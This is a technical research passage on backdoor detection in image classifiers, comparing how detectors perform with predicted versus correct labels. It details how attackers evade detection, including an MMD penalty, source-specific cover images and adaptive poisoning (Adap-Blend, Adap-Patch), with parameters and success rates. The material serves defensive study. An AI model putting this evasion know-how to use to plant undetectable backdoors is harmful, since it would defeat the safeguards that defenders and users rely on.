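Some out-of-distribution detectors, such as the one that *MahaVar* (2026) builds on, ignore the predicted label and measure the distance to the nearest class. They commonly use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much representations normally vary in each direction. A 9 that the model misclassifies then scores as normal if its representation is still close to those of other 9s. In the last hidden layer, the nearest class is usually the predicted one, so ignoring the prediction should make more difference in earlier layers.

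The nearest-class distance can miss an 8 stamped with a small square in the corner, because the image may also be close to the eights. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that this distance often fails on outliers that resemble a known class, and the stamped 8 is probably such an outlier. The method no longer detects the mismatch between an image that looks like an 8 and a prediction of 7.

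The evidence doesn't clearly favour using either the predicted class or the nearest class. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-10's original labels, the nearest-class Mahalanobis detector reached a best AUROC of 96.1%, and the Gram-matrix detector, which uses the predicted class, reached 94.5%. When 40% of the human-supplied training labels were wrong, the Mahalanobis detector's best AUROC was 86.7% and the Gram-matrix detector's was 88.6%. The two detectors differ in much more than the class they use, and neither was being used to detect triggers.

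A second model can supply the labels, but if it has no backdoor, grouping inputs by its labels scatters the triggered ones. It is better to keep the deployed model's groups and examine the inputs that the two models label differently. Suppose the second model is also 94% accurate, has no backdoor and makes errors unrelated to the deployed model's. Among the inputs that the deployed model labels 7, the second model would give a different label to the 95 stamped images, nearly all of the 599 other mislabeled images and about 560 real sevens. Triggered inputs would make up about 7.6% of this set, compared with 0.9% of the whole group. A detector could then look for the trigger by clustering this much smaller set.

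Checking a deployed model's predictions with a second model requires the second model to be free of the backdoor, and repairing a copy of the deployed model may not remove it. Xie and colleagues tested four repair methods on CIFAR-10 by measuring the repaired model's confidence in the deployed model's prediction. The average AUROC over 12 attacks ranged from 97.0% for the best method to 58.6% for one that removes inactive neurons. Against the small BadNet patch, that method scored 10.1%, far worse than chance. The repaired model still had the backdoor, so it was more confident in the deployed model's predictions on triggered inputs than on clean ones.

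A person can label a random sample of a group by hand to find out how many clean inputs the model misclassifies and which classes they come from. A sample of 200 inputs from the example's target group should contain about 12 misclassified clean images and two triggered ones. It has about an 85% chance of including at least one triggered image, but the person must still recognise the trigger. A sample of 200 from the whole batch would have only an 18% chance of including one.

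Labelling flagged inputs is a better use of the same effort. In the mixed cluster of 599 errors and 95 stamped images, labelling 50 images would reveal about seven stamped ones, and a visible square on all seven would be easy to notice. The defender can also repeat the labelling after conditions change to measure the new false alarm rate.

A few hundred hand labels are probably less useful as a replacement for a large reference set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared class statistics from a small, correctly labeled validation set with those from a much larger training set that had some wrong labels. The Mahalanobis detectors worked better with the larger set, even when over 30% of its labels were wrong. The Gram-matrix detector did better with the correct labels. Careful labels may therefore be worth the effort for a detector like Beatrix, although the gain in that comparison was small.

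## Detection failures that correct labels would not cure

Grouping stamped eights with real sevens helps detection only if their representations differ. If the two have the same distribution of representations, activation clustering and spectral signatures cannot separate them, even if the model classifies every clean input correctly and the backdoor never fails.

For a detector that searches within groups, the correct labels are training-style labels, meaning the labels inputs would have had in a poisoned training set. A clean input gets its true class, and a triggered input gets the target class. Giving triggered inputs their true classes instead would scatter them across groups. If a detector fails with training-style labels, a more accurate substitute for those labels won't fix the failure.

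A poor score on deployed inputs is not by itself evidence against using predicted labels. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, activation clustering had a perfect AUROC against BadNet but weak AUROCs against Blend and WaNet, even though the models had similar clean accuracy.

### Training a model to hide its backdoor

The clearest evidence comes from Xia and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2021 as *A Statistical Difference Reduction Method for Escaping Backdoor Detection*. Their attacker trains the model, as a contractor might, and can therefore change what the training rewards. They add a penalty for any difference between the representations of clean and triggered images in the target class. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets A and B:

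MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Similarity is high for representations that lie close together. If the two sets follow the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the penalty is about zero. The attacker averages the penalty over three layers and adds it to the usual training loss with a weight of 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered average clean accuracy only from 90.7% to 90.2% and the attack success rate only from 99.3% to 99.2%. On nearly every distance measure, triggered inputs ended up closer to the clean members of the target class than the nearest other class was.

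Xia and colleagues sorted test inputs by prediction and ran three detectors at each layer. Besides activation clustering and spectral signatures, they used subspace reconstruction, which finds the main directions of variation in 200 clean images and flags inputs that those directions describe poorly. The table gives activation clustering's average F1 in percent, for samples with as many triggered inputs as clean ones:

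| Data, sample size and training | Earliest layer tested | Middle layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100, ordinary backdoor | 97.8 | 99.1 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 500, ordinary backdoor | 98.6 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 500, with penalty | 59.8 | 54.6 | 64.5 |
| CelebA, 100, ordinary backdoor | 89.8 | 96.3 | 93.9 |
| CelebA, 500, ordinary backdoor | 96.5 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| CelebA, 500, with penalty | 63.0 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

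When half of the inputs carry a trigger, a detector that flags every input has an F1 of 66.7%. All six F1 scores with the penalty are lower than that, so even a score of 60% is worse than flagging everything.

Predicted labels can't explain the drop on CIFAR-10, because they were about as accurate with the penalty as without it. The results for ordinary backdoors are good evidence that clustering can work with predicted labels even on a sample of 100, at least when half the inputs are triggered.

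The paper gives less detail on spectral signatures. It calls the results for the other two detectors "similar", and the 2021 version reports that F1 fell from 90–100% to 60–70% for all three. The only spectral scores in the text are for a weaker attack that penalises differences only in the last hidden layer. At the earliest layer tested, spectral signatures then scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on CelebA, and activation clustering scored 96.2% and 97.7%. An attacker who hides the trigger in one layer can leave it visible in another, so a defender should test several layers.

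Those spectral scores are surprisingly high for samples that are half triggered. The standard score is squared and, as explained earlier, fails at that share. Xia and colleagues don't mention squaring and may not have used it. Without squaring, triggered and clean inputs fall at opposite ends of the scale, so a defender who knows which end is suspicious can separate them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the standard method.

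Xia and colleagues also tested samples with fewer triggered inputs, but they show those results only in charts. F1 scores at different shares of triggered inputs aren't directly comparable, because the F1 score from flagging everything changes with the share. With one triggered input for every ten clean ones, that score is only 16.7%.

The Neural Cleanse audit, a defence that doesn't compare representations, could still reconstruct patch triggers from models trained with the penalty, though less reliably on CelebA.

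### Triggers that depend on the source class

An attacker who can only supply training data can also make the two kinds of input harder to separate. *Demon in the Variant* describes a source-specific attack, TaCT, that does this by adding correctly labeled cover images that contain the trigger.

Without cover images, a network can learn to predict the target class from the trigger alone. In one experiment, researchers added the trigger to 200 traffic sign images from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trained network then assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images from all classes, and to 98.7% of triggered random images that showed no traffic sign. The trigger dominates the network's representation of such inputs, which makes them easy to distinguish from real members of the target class.

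Cover images make that shortcut unreliable. The network has to detect both the trigger and features of the source class, so the trigger has less influence on the representation. In a plot of the two main directions of variation in the target class, clean and triggered images formed separate groups for an ordinary backdoor but overlapped for TaCT.

They measured the effect on activation clustering with 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models and 320 CIFAR-10 models for each kind of attack. The table gives the percentage of clean classes that the detector wrongly flagged:

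| Infected classes detected | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 21.1 |
| 99% | 0 | 90.6 | 0 | 47.8 |

Label errors probably didn't cause these detection failures, because the paper's traffic-sign models were about 96% to 97% accurate with either kind of backdoor. STRIP, which doesn't sort inputs by label, also failed. At a setting that caught 95% of triggered inputs, its false positive rate on traffic signs rose from 1.8% to 75.4%.

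A better detector can still separate some of these inputs. SCAn did so in the original tests. In a later comparison, *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), SPECTRE removed every TaCT image from a CIFAR-10 training set, while activation clustering removed 33.1% and spectral signatures 62.9%. The clustering failure therefore reflects the limits of 2-means as much as the representations. SCAn isn't dependable, though, since it removed all the TaCT images on CIFAR-10 but none on traffic signs.

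### Poisoned data designed to defeat separation

Xia and colleagues tried to hide the representation difference through poisoned data alone and found it hard, because the newly trained network kept learning an easier and more visible rule. Qi and colleagues, the team behind confusion training, had more success. (Their paper is a retitled version of *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*.)

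Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch add triggered images from all classes to the training set with their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. Both attacks also use a weaker trigger in training than at deployment. Adap-Blend overlays a random half of a picture on each poisoned training image at 15% opacity, and the whole picture on deployed inputs at 20%. Adap-Patch puts one of four faint patches on each poisoned training image and uses two opaque ones at deployment.

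The CIFAR-10 experiments used 150 poisoned images with the target label, or 0.3% of the data. The table compares each attack with a version that uses the same picture or patches in the ordinary way. Apart from the first row, it gives the percentage of those 150 images that each detector removed:

| | Ordinary Blend | Adap-Blend | Ordinary patches | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 89.0 | 76.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
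| Activation clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 | 13.3 | 62.7 | 10.0 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 | 6.9 | 94.7 | 0.0 |

Every detector sorted the images by given label, so wrong predictions did not affect the results. Activation clustering also failed against both ordinary versions, although it removed every poisoned image in a standard BadNet attack. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, activation clustering and SCAn removed no poisoned images even when the trigger was a conspicuous Firefox logo, while SPECTRE removed all of them. Label-based detectors can thus fail even with correct given labels and a visible trigger not designed to evade them.

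SPECTRE's failure against Adap-Blend comes more from the correctly labelled triggered images than from the small number of poisoned images. In an ordinary Blend attack with only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. Without the correctly labelled triggered images, it removed 67.3% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images. With 200 correctly labelled triggered images, it removed none, but the attack success rate also fell from 89.0% to 74.1%.

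The representations of clean and poisoned images still differed slightly. Spectral signatures removed 13.3% and 10.0% of the poisoned images, while removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 4%. Training a linear classifier to separate clean from poisoned images also revealed a difference. On another network, VGG-16, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poisoned images in both adaptive attacks.

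These are training-set results, and they may not carry over to deployment, where the trigger is stronger. STRIP provides a useful comparison because Qi and colleagues ran it in both settings, with a false positive rate of about 10%:

| Attack | Caught in training data | Caught at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Adap-Patch | 21.3% | 99.9% |

The opaque patches that made Adap-Patch succeed also made it easier for STRIP to detect. They might make it easier for representation-based detectors to catch too, but Qi and colleagues tested those only on training data. To evade STRIP, an attacker can choose different patches at deployment and accept a lower success rate.

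Such attacks now motivate some defence research. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025), for example, argues that recent attacks can easily break the separation these detectors need.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some models respond to triggers even though nobody poisoned them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 of these "natural backdoors" in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the class the researchers chose.

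In these cases, the trigger activates features the model learned from ordinary data. For example, a patch that resembles part of a bird could activate some of the same features as a real bird. The representation then contains no signal that the model learned only from poisoned images.

The overlap mentioned earlier in activation clustering's silhouette scores comes from tests of such triggers on 20 ImageNet models. The researchers attribute this overlap to the use of normal features.

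The size of the groups could also have contributed to the failure on triggers that work on all classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 50 validation images in each. If the researchers stamped every validation image, the target group would have held more than 900 triggered images for every clean one, and 2-means would probably have split the triggered majority between its two clusters. The method also failed on triggers that work on a single source class. That class has only 50 images to stamp, so clean and triggered images would have been about equally common, which makes this failure better evidence that the representations overlap.

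STRIP did badly here too. For patch-like triggers that work on every class, it missed at least 20% of triggered images on 17 of 20 models at a false positive rate of 1%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) gives a more general reason for such failures. It argues that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature, so no method can detect backdoors in general. The paper then assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and derives a detector with theoretical guarantees from this assumption. Better labels don't remove the need for such an assumption.

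### Measuring the cost of predicted labels

A researcher can separate label errors from other failures by running the same detector twice on the same inputs:

1. Collect images that the model was not trained on, add the trigger to some of them, and record each image's true class.
2. Compute all the representations once.
3. Sort the inputs by training-style label and run the detector.
4. Sort them by predicted label and run it again with the same settings.
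5. Compare the two detection rates at the same false positive rate.

Only the gap between the two results measures the effect of using predicted labels. The misses that remain with training-style labels have other causes. Here are two made-up results at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Trigger | Caught with training-style labels | Caught with predicted labels | Loss from predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
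| Visible patch | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| Trigger hidden in the representations | 15% | 14% | 1 point |

Using predicted labels lowered detection of the hidden trigger by only one point, and the detector would have missed 85% of triggered inputs even with correct labels. Someone who saw only the predicted-label results might wrongly blame the labels for these misses. Predicted labels can also improve detection, because grouping by prediction sometimes makes clean groups more uniform.

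If a detector performs close to chance with both training-style and predicted labels, a small difference between the two results is little evidence that predicted labels are harmless, because they can hardly make the detector worse. The researcher should therefore measure their effect with a trigger that the detector can find when it has training-style labels. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with different proportions of triggered inputs, including some low enough that misclassified clean inputs outnumber triggered ones.

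Triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails need separate treatment, because training-style labels put them in the target group while predicted labels usually leave them in their original class. If the researcher leaves them out of both runs, the gap between the runs reflects only misclassified clean inputs. A further comparison that includes them shows how many failed attacks the detector misses. This matters for Adap-Blend, whose trigger fails on almost a quarter of images.

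An older training-set result can't replace the run that uses training-style labels, because the trigger's strength may also differ between training data and deployment. It did for Adap-Patch, where STRIP's detection rate differed by 78.6 points between the two. Grouping by label caused none of that difference, because STRIP doesn't group inputs.

If the detector does badly with training-style labels, the researcher can train a classifier to distinguish clean from triggered representations in the target group. The researcher must test it on held-out images, because a classifier using hundreds of activations can separate a small training sample perfectly by chance. If the classifier succeeds on the held-out images, the representations contain a usable difference that the detector misses, and a better detector may help. If it fails, the researcher should try other layers or a method that doesn't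 depend on representations.

Published results rarely allow a comparison between predicted and correct labels. Abad and colleagues listed the datasets, attacks, poisoning rates, metrics and defender's knowledge for each of the 183 defences they reviewed, but not which label a detector used. Readers therefore can't tell from the review how many tests relied on predicted labels.

Evidence about hidden triggers is also limited. Researchers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence for about 58% of the defences, but only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. Abad and colleagues distinguish stealth in the image from stealth in the representations. They class WaNet as hard to see in the image but visible in the representations, and Adap-Blend as easy to see in the image but hidden in the representations. A detector that catches a nearly invisible trigger may therefore never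 have been tested on one that is hidden in the representations.

About 80% of the papers provide source code, so researchers could run the missing comparison for many existing detectors. The comparison requires no new training, because only the labels used for sorting change, while the model, images and representations stay the same.
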